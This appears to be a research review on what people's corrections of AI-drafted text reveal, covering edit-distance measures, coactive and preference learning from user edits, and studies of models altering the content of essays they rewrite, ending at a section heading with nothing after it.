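# What people's corrections of AI-drafted text show about what the model missed

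## What a correction is and what a draft can get wrong

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people use AI for help with writing. Much of that help is drafting. A person asks a large language model for an email, a speech or a comment on a council plan, and gets back something that looks finished. A large language model is a program that generates text after training on a very large body of writing. A draft is any text a model produces for a person, whether from a bare request, from notes or from something the person has already written. A correction is whatever the person then does to put the draft right.

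Corrections are especially interesting when the draft states the person's own view. A view includes a claim, the conditions on it, how strongly the person holds it and their reasons for it. A draft can take the right side and still sound too sure, or give reasons the person would never give. Corrections are one of the few visible signs of these errors, and an assistant meant to adapt to its user has to rely largely on such signs.

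People correct a draft either by changing its words themselves (a direct edit) or by asking the model to change them (an edit request). A complaint such as "this is too formal" also counts as an edit request, because the person wants a different text. Both kinds of correction occur in *Rambler in the Wild* (2025), a diary study of a tool for writing by speech. One participant typed additions when they already knew the exact words. Another steered the model with messages like "Not that intense. Make it sound like he is scared."

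A direct edit gives exact wording without explaining it, while an edit request often gives a direction but not the wording. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026), which studies whether models can predict edit requests, breaks each request into small edits, each with a target (the part of the text to alter) and a change (what to do to it). The request "too formal" has a change but no particular target. Even the direction can be hard to express. In *PersonaMail* (2026), a study of email writing with AI, people who asked for a "polite" or "casual" message often found that the label had not conveyed the tone they wanted. Other requests correct the model's misreading of an earlier message. One student in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) had to explain to ChatGPT that it should keep the whole essay and only reduce the word count.

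People rarely say directly whether a draft is good or bad. In *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025) sorted the follow-up messages in large sets of real writing sessions and found explicit praise, explicit displeasure and courtesies in only 1 to 5% of sessions. People more often ask for another style, ask for more or less content, or reword their original request, which leaves someone else to infer what was wrong with the draft.

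### How a model fills in a draft

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further on example answers and on judgements of which answers are better. When someone asks for a draft, the model works from the request, the earlier conversation, and any notes or text the person has pasted in. That material usually determines only a fraction of the choices a paragraph requires, and the habits the model acquired in training determine the rest.

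How much the model fills in from those habits depends on the input. In the main experiment by Röttger and colleagues, models wrote paragraphs of political opinion from one of three inputs: a rating from 0 to 100 of how far the person agreed with a proposition, two or more bullet points of reasons, or a full paragraph in the person's own words. A model given only the rating had to supply every reason itself. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) required almost as little input. Participants edited AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and letters of apology, and had to provide at least 30 characters of detail, which is five or six words. The instruction for the vows asked the model for about 150 words.

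When a request leaves details open, a model fills them in with defaults that seem to come from its training text but need not be the most common patterns there. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models five versions of the request "write a story", with no other guidance, and collected 20,000 stories. Just over half included a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, among them the names Elias, Mara and Elara. One of the four models has public training data, so they could look for the source. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the later stages of that model's training contained any of the eleven words. Hamilton and Mimno leave open why those few stories had so much influence. Models presumably have defaults in opinion writing too.

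A model's defaults are often what the person wanted, which is why short requests can work. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 60 plausible requirements for three kinds of task, left some out of the instructions and checked whether models met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a weather warning in travel advice. The instructions were for software products and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well a current model drafts someone's opinion. The finding that models meet format requirements more reliably than conditional ones seems more likely to carry over. An unstated "only if" in a person's opinion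 is more like the weather warning than the opening summary.

### Three faults

A draft that departs from what a person meant may have lost or changed something the person said. It may also lack something the person meant but never said, or have the right content in the wrong register or personal style.

*The GDN-CC Dataset* (Lequeu, Labat and colleagues, 2026) contains many examples of drafts that lost or altered the original content. Models rewrote contributions to the Grand Débat National, a 2019 French national consultation, as short, self-contained arguments, and five paid graduate students of political science corrected the results. One citizen wanted all of Europe's universities mobilised to build an open-source browser, search engine and email service. The model left out the universities, and an annotator put them back.

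In 100 corrected rewrites that Lequeu and colleagues examined by hand, 72% of the errors were analysis or conclusions that the citizen had not written, and 12% were lost or mistaken content. Most of the rest were awkward phrasing. The models added material despite instructions not to. For instance, when a citizen asked for cuts to the running costs, benefits and number of elected officials, the model added that this would bring significant savings in public spending. The citizen may well think so, but did not give that reason. A reason is part of a position, so "altered" has to cover additions as well as losses.

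People reviewing rewrites of their own words notice both small and large losses. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), participants reviewed AI revisions of requirements they had stated, and few thought anything important was missing. Of those few, one objected that the revision had replaced words meant to stay, and another that it had missed the core of the requirement.

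**Content the person never gave.** Kikuta describes a user who had a model polish an email requesting a training session, then asked it to add that the team's regular Monday meeting could host the session. The user had not mentioned the meeting earlier in the conversation. This is a new-information correction, which adds something the model had not been told and could not infer. Such corrections recur in records of everyday chatbot use. They are a poor guide to the draft's quality, since even a perfect writer with the same material would have needed them, but they do show what the person thought worth adding after seeing the draft.

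The French annotators could not have made this kind of correction, because they had no access to the citizen and could only compare the rewrite with the citizen's text. Corrections by third parties can therefore show what a rewrite lost or changed, but not what the author left unsaid.

**Wrong register or personal style.** Register is the level of formality and the kind of vocabulary that suit a situation and an audience. The same person writes "my dad" to a friend and "my father" to a solicitor. Personal style is the set of language habits that distinguish one writer from others. Baumler and colleagues separate it from variation that the situation produces, a long-standing distinction in linguistics. Their participants' edits included changing "assistance" to "help" and "cozy" to "comfortable".

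The distinction affects how widely an assistant should apply what it learns from such changes. If "help" was a matter of register, the change applies to letters to this kind of reader, while a change made for personal style should apply to nearly everything the person writes. The swap looks the same either way. Some word swaps also correct facts. One participant replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call", and participants reported factual corrections in about 31% of the drafts, even though those drafts were based on details they had supplied.

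### A worked example

In an invented example, a resident wants to comment on a council's plans and gives a model one line of notes: "I support the cycle lane on Mill Road only if the bus stop stays." The model writes: "I support the dedicated cycling infrastructure on Mill Road. It is vital for our town." The resident edits this directly and sends: "I support the cycle lane on Mill Road. It is vital for our town. I support it only if the bus stop stays, because my mother uses that stop."

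The restored condition shows that the draft had lost content. The condition was in the notes, and without it the draft states a different position, one that the council could count as unconditional support. The clause about the mother's use of the stop is a new-information correction, because the notes never mentioned it. Both corrections appear in the same new sentence, so a reader needs the notes to tell which half the model should have written and which half it could not have written. A record of only drafts and final versions, no matter how large, cannot show how much of what people add is repair and how much is new.

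Replacing "dedicated cycling infrastructure" with "cycle lane" looks like a correction of register, because the draft used the vocabulary of a planning document and the resident writes as a neighbour. But "dedicated" might suggest a track with a kerb between bicycles and cars, which is more than the resident asked for. In that case, the edit corrects content that the draft altered. Or the resident may never use words like "infrastructure", which would make the edit a matter of personal style. An edit request might have shown the reason. "Stop sounding like the planning department" would point to register, and "it's only a painted lane" would point to content.

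The model also wrote "vital", which the resident did not change. The resident may agree that the lane is vital, or may have thought "vital", "useful" and "welcome" were all good enough for a comment to the council. Or the resident may have been looking for the bus stop and read past the word. Someone who would give up the lane to keep a bus stop may not regard the lane as vital, which is a slight sign of oversight, but people can consider two things vital and still rank them. We cannot tell from the edit which explanation is right, because the word would have stayed in the text in all three cases.

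If the resident agreed with the strong word, the assistant should keep it next time. If the resident didn't care, the choice hardly matters. If the resident overlooked the word and would have struck it out had anyone pointed to it, the assistant should drop it. Meanwhile, the council receives a claim about strength that the resident never made. The same uncertainty applies to a whole text when a person makes an empty edit, leaving the draft exactly as it is. Writers in the experiments by Röttger and colleagues did this with most of their drafts.

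### Measuring the size of an edit

Researchers who compare thousands of drafts with their corrected versions usually measure how much changed by edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, counted in characters or words, that turn one text into another.

The first sentence of the invented draft, "I support the dedicated cycling infrastructure on Mill Road", can be changed to "I support the cycle lane on Mill Road" in three edits, by deleting "dedicated", replacing "cycling" with "cycle" and replacing "infrastructure" with "lane". Three is the minimum because none of those three original words appears in the new sentence, and removing each one takes at least one edit. The edit distance, counted in words, is therefore 3.

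Three changed words matter more in a sentence than in an essay, so papers usually divide the number of changes by length. They report the results on two scales that run in opposite directions. A normalised distance divides the count by, for example, the length of the longer text, which gives 3/9, or 0.33, and 0 means identical. A similarity ratio subtracts that distance from 1, which gives 0.67, and 1 means identical. Röttger and colleagues report a median ratio of 0.96 and describe most edits as minor; a reader who mistook 0.96 for a distance would conclude that people had rewritten almost everything. Baumler and colleagues use word error rate, which is a distance in words divided by the length of whichever text serves as the reference, so identical texts score 0.

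Formulas also differ in smaller ways. Some count a substitution as a deletion plus an insertion and divide by the combined length of both texts, which would raise the similarity of the two Mill Road sentences from 0.67 to 0.71. Figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same units and formula.

Edit distance is most informative when there are three texts to compare. Among the rewrites that their annotators corrected, Lequeu and colleagues found that the model's version was on average 128 characters from the citizen's text and the corrected version was 87, so correction had moved the text back towards its source. Much of the correction was deletion, since 40% of the corrected versions were contained whole in the model's version, ignoring punctuation.

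None of these measures reflects what the changed words mean. Changing "The council should move the bus stop" to "The council should not move the bus stop" reverses the position but counts as a one-word edit. By the same count, the switch to "cycle lane", which may have changed only the tone, is three times as large. Adding "not" to a 120-word comment leaves the similarity ratio above 0.99. A character-based ratio of 0.96 on a paragraph of that length could result from several such reversals, or from a few commas and a swapped adjective.

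## Theory of what an edit tells a model

Counting the words a person changed doesn't show whether the new text is ideal, somewhat better than the draft, or just what they had when they ran out of patience. Any method of learning from edits has to assume an answer, and the methods that theorists have analysed assume different ones. They differ most clearly in how they treat drafts that people send unchanged.

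### Coactive learning

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) assumes only that users improve on what a system gives them. In each round, the system receives a request and presents a result, such as a page of search results or a translation, and the user responds with a better one. *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) points out that someone who corrects a machine translation need not produce the best possible translation. It models the user as picking the best option from the limited set the user considers.

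Let U(y) be the utility of a text y, meaning how much it is worth to the user for the request at hand. If d is the draft, e the edited text and b the best possible text, the condition on the edit is:

U(e) − U(d) ≥ α × [U(b) − U(d)] − ξ

The bracket on the right is the largest improvement anyone could make to the draft. The edit has to achieve at least a fraction α of that improvement, where 0 < α ≤ 1. The slack ξ allows for edits that achieve less or make the text worse. The system never observes U, and the learning method doesn't require the values of α or ξ.

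Shivaswamy and Joachims then assume that utility is a weighted sum of features of the text. The system starts with all its weights w at zero and always presents the text that scores highest under its current weights. After each edit it updates them:

new w = w + φ(e) − φ(d)

Here φ(y) is the list of feature values of text y. The update moves the weights towards the features of the edited text and away from those of the draft.

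This example uses two features, "condition kept" and "plain wording", each equal to 1 if the text has it and 0 if not. The draft about Mill Road dropped the condition about the bus stop and used planning vocabulary, so its features are (0, 0). The resident's version has both features, so its features are (1, 1), and the weights move from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For the next comment, a draft that keeps the resident's condition and uses plain words scores 2, one that keeps the condition in planning language scores 1, and one like the original scores 0. The system presents the draft that scores 2.

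Suppose the resident's true weights are 3 for the condition and 1 for plain wording. The edit then gains all 4 available units, which satisfies the inequality even with α at 1. Restoring only the condition would have gained 3 of the 4 (α of 0.75), and changing only the wording would have gained 1 (α of 0.25). The update gave both features the same weight because a single edit that changes both can't show which mattered more. Later edits in which the resident restores a condition but leaves the jargon would show that the condition matters more.

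Whatever the two texts share cancels out. "Vital" appears in both, so a feature for strong claims would have the same value in φ(e) and φ(d), and its weight would not change. The clause about the mother's bus stop has no effect either, because neither feature covers it.

The regret of a round is U(b) − U(d), the amount by which the draft fell short of the best text. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that after T rounds the average regret is at most

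(sum of all ξ) / (αT) + 2R‖u‖ / (α√T)

where u is the list of the user's true weights, ‖u‖ is its length as a vector, and R is the greatest length that a feature list φ(y) can have. If every edit meets the condition without slack, only the second term remains, and it halves each time the number of edits quadruples. In the example, R is √2 and ‖u‖ is √10. With α at 0.5 and no slack, the bound is 1.79 after 100 rounds and 0.18 after 10,000, on a scale where the worst draft has a regret of 4. One edit was enough in the example, but the bound has to cover the worst case, and Shivaswamy and Joachims construct cases in which no method can improve on the 1/√T rate.

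They checked the basic assumption on the search records of 16 students. For each query they moved the results that the student had clicked to the top of the list, then used five assessors' judgements to compare the new ranking with the original. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing, so the ranking stayed the same. Edits to one's own words are more deliberate than clicks and may be more reliable, but the study doesn't test that.

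*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to language models, which do not score texts by adding up a few features. The paper's bound keeps the slack term but replaces the second term with the total loss of whatever method learns to rank edited texts above drafts, divided by αT. This part of the average regret therefore shrinks as long as the total loss grows more slowly than the number of edits.

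### Three readings of one edit

Coactive learning uses an edit only as a comparison between the draft and the edited text. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, observe that the record of an edit can also be interpreted in two other ways. Each record has a context x (the request and anything else the model was given), a draft d and an edited text e.

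Under the imitation reading, e is a model answer. Training maximises the average of

log π(e | x)

where π(e | x) is the probability that the model in training would write e in context x.

Under the preference reading, e is only better than d. Misra and colleagues use direct preference optimisation, a standard method for training on comparisons, which maximises the average of

log σ( β log [π(e | x) / π₀(e | x)] − β log [π(d | x) / π₀(d | x)] )

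Here π₀ is the model that wrote the draft, σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and β is a positive constant. The expression rises when the new model is more likely than π₀ to write the edited text, and falls when it is more likely than π₀ to write the draft.

Under the cost reading, the edit distance is a penalty on the draft. Training has two steps. The first fits a function f that predicts the cost of a draft, by minimising the average of

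(f(x, d) − cost)²

The second trains the model to minimise the average over its own drafts y of

f(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The second part of this expression penalises drifting from the original model. For their proofs, Misra and colleagues replace f with the highest edit cost still consistent with the records, so that the model is not rewarded for kinds of draft on which there is little data. They consider that version impractical to compute in general. Their experiments measure edit cost by Levenshtein distance, following *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024).

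The resident's edit comes to 18 words. The switch to "cycle lane" accounts for 3, the restored condition for 9 and the clause about the mother for 6. Training the model to imitate the edited comment would make all of it more likely, including the word "vital" and the clause about the mother. The preference reading uses only the fact that the resident preferred the edited comment to the draft.

### The balance equation

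To compare the three methods, Misra and colleagues need a model of the user. Let q(e | x, d) be the probability that the user turns draft d into text e, and let c(x, y) be the average cost of the user's edits to a text y. The target is the model π⋆ that minimises this cost plus the penalty for drift. It gives each text y a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(−c(x, y)/β). Their main assumption, the balance equation, is:

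q(e | x, d) / q(d | x, e) = π⋆(e | x) / π⋆(d | x)

If the target model is five times as likely to write e as d, the user is five times as likely to change d into e as to change e into d.

The Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of preferences in this field, follows in a few steps. A pair of texts d and e can enter the records in two ways. Either the model wrote d and the user changed it to e, or the model wrote e and the user changed it to d. The probability that e was the edited version is therefore

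π₀(d) q(e | d) / [π₀(d) q(e | d) + π₀(e) q(d | e)]

leaving out x for brevity. The balance equation allows π⋆(e) and π⋆(d) to replace the two q terms. Substituting the formula for π⋆ then puts π₀(d) × π₀(e) into every term, where it cancels, which leaves:

P(e preferred to d) = σ( [c(d) − c(e)] / β )

In a Bradley–Terry model, the chance that one option is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Here, a text's score is the negative of the amount of editing it would need, and the difference is divided by β (the last line of the printed derivation omits this division). If the draft would need β more editing than the edited text, the edited text is preferred with probability 0.73. If the draft would need 3β more, the probability is 0.95. Direct preference optimisation assumes preferences of this form, usually for pairs in which the model wrote both texts. The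 derivation justifies using it when the user wrote one of them.

The balance equation implies that a user who ever changes d into e must sometimes change e back into d. Misra and colleagues give an example with N possible texts, in which the user has some extra chance γ of moving to the best text and otherwise picks one of the N at random. With N at 10 and γ at 0.3, a user who receives the best text keeps it 37% of the time and otherwise replaces it with a worse one. The equation is probably a fair approximation for matters of taste, since someone might well swap "help" and "assist" in either direction on different days. It is probably a poor one for conditions and claims, since the resident who restored "only if the bus stop stays" would hardly delete it from a draft that already had it.

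Their other assumption about the user is that, whatever the draft, the user has at least some chance of producing the best text:

q(b | x, d) ≥ γ > 0

Together, the two assumptions imply that one round of editing reduces the distance between the mix of texts and the target to at most 1 − γ times its original value. If the model's mix already matches the target exactly, editing leaves the mix unchanged, though individual drafts may still change.

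### When each reading does better

For imitation, the bound on the error has one part that shrinks as edits accumulate and another that more data does not reduce. The second part is proportional to (1 − γ) times the distance between the original model and the target. With γ at 0.1, up to 90% of that distance may remain after training. Imitation therefore suits users who tend to keep editing until the text is what they want, or a model that was already close to what they want.

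The bound for the preference reading does not contain γ, so an edit that goes only part of the way can still be useful. The bound depends on coverage, or how well the recorded pairs distinguish between the models that training might produce. The method needs more edits when coverage is worse. For example, if all the recorded edits concern greetings, they do little to distinguish between models that treat conditions differently.

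The theorem for the cost reading uses neither the balance equation nor the condition on γ. It requires more edits if the original model rarely writes the drafts that the target favours, or if the cost is a complicated function of the text. Misra and colleagues conclude that learning the cost is most efficient when that function is simple, the original model is close enough to the target, and the other two methods work poorly.

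All three results measure success by π⋆, which depends on edit cost, so apart from the penalty for drift, the best text is the one that people change least. In coactive learning, the best text is the one worth most to the user. The two standards agree when people edit in proportion to what is wrong. They differ over a missing "not", which takes one word to fix however much it matters. The theory works with any measure of edit cost, so a developer could choose one that gives more weight to a reversed claim than to a swapped adjective.

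### Facts the model never had

All of these methods have trouble with new-information corrections, because such corrections depend on something outside x. Research on agents that learn by imitation has made this difficulty precise. In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) consider a teacher that can use a full map and a student that has only a camera. If two situations look identical to the student but the teacher acts differently in them, the student has to behave the same way in both, so it can't match the teacher. Some error will remain however many demonstrations the student gets.

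*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes how the student instead learns the teacher's behaviour averaged over the hidden information. In one example, the goal is at the left or right end of a corridor, and only the teacher knows which. The student learns to step left or right with equal probability until it can see one of the ends.

The same thing would happen with drafts. Suppose two residents give the model the same line of notes about Mill Road. One adds to the draft that her mother uses the stop, and the other adds that his daughter takes the bus to school. If the two additions are equally common, the best imitator gives each a probability of one half, and its average loss cannot fall below log 2, about 0.69, per comment. The trained model would also give each resident the other's reason about half the time, and would mention a mother in comments for people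 who had said nothing about one.

Mammadov and colleagues address this problem by training the teacher to act only on information that the student can also recover. For drafts, the equivalent would be to train the model only on the parts of an edit that the notes support. The model would learn to keep the condition but would learn nothing from the mention of the mother. The cost reading needs the same restriction, since no model could have used those notes to write 6 of the 18 words it counted against the draft.

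What counts as new information depends on what the model can access. Misra and colleagues allow the context to include the user's calendar and the document the user is working on. A model with access to the calendar could have included the regular Monday meeting that Kikuta's user had to add to an email, but few assistants will have a record of why someone cares about a bus stop.

### Drafts that nobody edits

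A user who never edits violates the condition on γ, because the probability that this user produces the best text is zero unless the draft is already the best text. The cost of every draft is also zero, so under the cost reading every draft is perfect. The formula for π⋆ then gives π₀, which makes the existing model optimal by definition. The theorem for the cost reading still holds, but it guarantees only that the user will edit little, which is true of this user whatever the draft contains.

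The other readings treat an unedited draft differently. Under imitation, the draft itself becomes the example to imitate. Under the preference reading, e and d are the same text, so the two halves of the formula cancel and the record has no effect on training. The coactive update is also zero, because φ(e) − φ(d) is zero. Shivaswamy and Joachims note that a system can detect such cases and drop them, and Tucker and colleagues usually make no update when their simulated user cannot improve a draft.

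The coactive regret bound supports this caution. When e equals d, the left side of the condition is zero, so the slack ξ must be at least α × [U(b) − U(d)]. The bound divides the slack by α, which gives U(b) − U(d), the regret of that draft. If every edit is empty, the theorem therefore guarantees only that the average regret is no greater than itself plus a positive number, which is true however good or bad the drafts are.

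Leaving a draft unedited can still be some evidence that it is good. By Bayes' rule, the strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely people are to leave a good draft alone than a bad one. Suppose half of all drafts are good and people never edit those. If they leave only 10% of bad drafts unedited, an unedited draft has a 91% chance of being good. If they leave 70% unedited, the chance is 59%, only slightly above the initial 50%. The second case is plausible because the writers in the main study by Röttger and colleagues edited only 23% of their drafts.

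Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, make a case for learning from inaction. They treat feedback of nearly every kind as a choice from a set of options, one of which may be to do nothing. If someone could have switched a robot off and didn't, that is evidence that they preferred what it was doing. In their model, the probability of choosing an option is

exp(β × its value) / (sum of exp(β × value) over all the options)

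where β now stands for how reliably the person picks the best option.

The inference depends on the set of options, which the learner usually has to guess. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to wrong conclusions. Keeping "vital" is evidence of a strong view only if the resident weighed it against a word such as "useful". A resident who never considered changing the word had only one option, so the probability of keeping it under the formula is 1 whatever the resident thinks.

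### When a person stops editing

Even people who edit usually stop before the text is ideal, because each further change takes effort. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models this trade-off. Each user minimises the mismatch between the output and their preference, plus λ times the effort of communicating that preference. The weight on effort, λ, is higher for a journalist with breaking news than for one with an afternoon to revise.

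Their users decide in advance how much effort to make. Applying the same trade-off one edit at a time gives a stopping rule. A person stops at text y when, for every change they have thought of that would turn y into some other text y′,

U(y′) − U(y) ≤ λ × k(y, y′)

where k(y, y′) is the effort of making the change, including the effort of finding the words.

The table applies the rule to the Mill Road draft, using invented numbers and omitting the clause about the mother. The resident's opinions stay the same, and only the weight given to effort changes.

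| Possible change | Gain | Effort | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the bus-stop condition | 10 | 3 | made | made | skipped |
| Write "cycle lane" | 2 | 1 | made | skipped | skipped |
| Replace "vital" with "useful" | 0.5 | 1 | skipped | skipped | skipped |

At λ = 1, the final comment still contains a word the resident would rather not have used. Imitation would teach the model to write it again. It would also break the condition on γ, since this resident never produces the best text, however many drafts they correct. Under the preference reading, the edit implies only that the edited comment is better than the draft, which is true. At λ = 4, the resident makes an empty edit, and the measured cost is zero even though the condition is missing.

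If a person follows the rule, each change they make is evidence of a gain greater than λk, so the edit shows a direction of improvement. A change they don't make shows only that the gain would have been at most λk, or that they never thought of it. A careful editor who corrects commas presumably has a low λ, which makes this limit tighter, so a claim they leave unchanged is better evidence of what they think than the same claim left by someone who fixes only names and dates.

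Castro and colleagues also work out which users don't correct the AI. In their model, preferences follow a normal distribution along one dimension, such as political leaning, and the default output matches the average preference. Users near the average accept the default. Those farther away explain what they want, in more detail the farther they are from the average, and those at the extremes may write without AI and so leave no draft to correct. The largest mismatch between preference and output is among users who accept the default but differ from it by almost enough to make a correction worthwhile.

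Castro and colleagues plot a case where λ and the standard deviation are both 1. Their formulas then place the edge of the silent group 0.87 standard deviations from the average, so about 61% of users fall inside it. They chose λ = 1 for illustration, so the percentage is not a forecast. But if real users behave at all like this, an assistant that pools edits from many people learns mainly from those with less common views and gets no edits from the people just inside the edge.

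## What models change when they rewrite a person's text

People may never correct a default that suits them badly, so corrections alone can't show how much there was to correct. Comparing a person's own text with a model's rewrite shows what the model changed even if the person corrects nothing. The original is a fairly good record of what the person meant, and they might have wanted to undo any of the changes.

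Researchers who have compared people's texts with models' rewrites agree that rewriting pushes most texts towards the same polished, formal style, but disagree about whether it also changes the texts' meaning.

### Student essays

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised the essay. The researchers then gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, which are smaller and cheaper versions of their makers' models. They used five instructions, which they call general, minimal, grammar, completion and expansion. In the main analysis the models also received the expert's comments, so the students' revisions show how much the writers themselves changed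 their essays in response to the same advice.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared meaning using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts. Each embedding is a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. The researchers reduced this space to two dimensions and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for the models' revisions were longer and mostly pointed the same way, into a region that contained none of the students' essays. After reading examples, the researchers described this shared direction as a move towards support for self-driving cars.

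The researchers measured vocabulary change by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. It is zero when the proportions are identical and rises as the texts share fewer words. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Under the general instruction, Claude Haiku changed the vocabulary least of the three models, with an average score of 0.476. Many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7.

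Models given the general instruction also cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and increased adjectives by 57 to 90%, while students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Cutting pronouns is partly a change of style, but it can also affect the writer's stated position. Deleting "I think", for example, makes a claim firmer.

### One draft, revised six ways

Abdulhai and colleagues print one student's draft next to the student's own revision and five revisions by GPT-5 mini. The draft opens with an accident in which a roommate's friends, on their way to a birthday celebration, swerved into a tree. The student weighs the arguments about self-driving cars, ends up wary of them, and would not buy one.

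The student revised this into an explicit argument that society should not popularise the cars, because they would make travellers less mindful, eliminate jobs and be vulnerable to bad weather. GPT-5 mini's general revision of the same draft kept the refusal to buy one, but concluded with support for the technology's "continued development and careful integration".

The model also changed facts and feelings that only the student could vouch for:

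| Instruction | One of GPT-5 mini's changes |
|---|---|
| Grammar | The claim that the cars "would be electric" became "if self-driving cars are electric" |
| Minimal | The accident now "has haunted" the student |
| General | The slippery road became icy, and the driver's judgement was impaired |
| Completion | The accident became preventable, with tiredness and possibly alcohol among its causes |
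| Expansion | The student seems to have been in the car, "laughing, distracted, in a rush" |

The draft mentioned tiredness and alcohol as general examples of things that affect driving, but the model's rewrite presented them as causes of this accident. Most of the changes in the table are additions, which were also the most common fault Lequeu and colleagues found in rewrites of French citizens' contributions.

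The student's revision also shows a limit of using human revisions as a baseline. This student changed their mind, added reasons and picked a side halfway through, which writers are free to do with their own essays but a model editing them is not. The students' arrows therefore show how much writers change their own essays, which could be more or less than a faithful editor should. They also suggest that a text can stay close to its starting point in an embedding while its author takes a much more definite position.

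### A reversed comparison

Another student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, and concluded that "perhaps" America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, editing under the grammar instruction, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently enough to get their advantages.

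The student's reason was that the benefits do not outweigh the drawbacks, but the edit changed it to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. Both can be true only if the benefits and drawbacks are exactly equal in weight. The edited reason counts against the conclusion that the original supported, so the sentence no longer makes sense as an argument.

The edit also dropped "perhaps", which made the conclusion firmer. It added a condition in a clause beginning with "until", which turned a doubt about whether the country is ready into a question of timing. In the student's previous sentence, the model added that the transition would last until production costs came down. The edits kept the main claim, that America is not ready, but changed its strength, its conditions and the reason for it. Neither of the student's sentences had a grammatical error.

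Two substitutions would undo the reversal, but it is probably easy to miss when skimming, because "outweigh", "not" and a word for each side are roughly where a student would expect them.

The expert's comments may have prompted some of the additions, for instance by asking for more detail, but they can hardly explain why the reason now contradicts the conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed a writer's conclusion even under the lighter instructions, and they support this with examples rather than a count. The case shows that a grammar edit can reverse a reason, but not how often this happens.

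### The wording of the instructions

Abdulhai and colleagues describe the minimal instruction as a request for only the necessary corrections, but the prompt in their appendix reads, "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." This prompt allows a model to replace every sentence, and the results look as if the models did. With the expert's comments, average vocabulary divergence under this instruction was at least 0.57 for all three models, higher than Claude Haiku's 0.476 under the general instruction. Pronouns fell by 31 to 56%. These figures are good evidence about full rewrites at constant length, but they provide little evidence about requests for light edits.

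The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", fits its label better, although it doesn't include an instruction to leave the content alone. The completion and expansion prompts require new material, so large changes are expected there.

The expert's comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model given them along with the grammar prompt had conflicting instructions. On one of the embedding maps, grammar edits made without the comments moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013. With the comments, Gemini's edits moved the essays by 0.033 and GPT-5 mini's by 0.042, about three times as far. On a map from a different embedding, these two models' grammar edits moved the essays by 0.039 and 0.051, compared with at least 0.24 under the minimal prompt.

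So someone who asks a model only to fix the grammar probably gets back text much closer to their own than the paper's headline results suggest. But not every change was larger with the comments; in general revisions, emotional language increased more without them.

### Essays on money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and 55 to write with GPT-4o mini available. About half of the second group didn't use the model or used it lightly, mostly for information or advice. The rest relied on it for much of their text. GPT-4o then classified each essay's answer as yes, no or neutral.

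The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. This is a relative increase, so the shares could be, for example, 17% compared with 10%, or 68% compared with 40%.

The 68.9% comes from comparing only the heavy users with the 45 people who had no access to the model. Access was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use the model. People without a firm view may have used it more, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem.

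In two of the published transcripts, heavy users asked for the balance that made their essays neutral. One asked the model for ideas, then told it to argue that people need money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The other asked for an objective paragraph, a subjective one, and a third that did justice to both. The model may still have influenced the first user, whose thesis resembles one of the ideas it had just listed.

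The three categories are also crude. "Money brings happiness only if it meets real needs" is a definite but conditional position, yet the classifier might well label it neutral. If so, some of the increase could come from conditional opinions rather than missing ones. The experiment is suggestive and fits with models' habit of presenting several sides, but it can't show that the model led anyone to give up an opinion.

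The participants' own ratings matter more for the study of corrections. Heavy AI users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI rated theirs, but both groups were about equally satisfied with the result. A person can evidently notice that a text doesn't sound like them and still be content to hand it in.

The light users' transcripts contain smaller shifts. One person wrote "money is not needed for happiness" and asked how to make the essay clearer. After a round of suggestions, the writer accepted the slightly weaker claim that money is "not strictly necessary" for happiness.

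### Asking a model to keep the writer's voice

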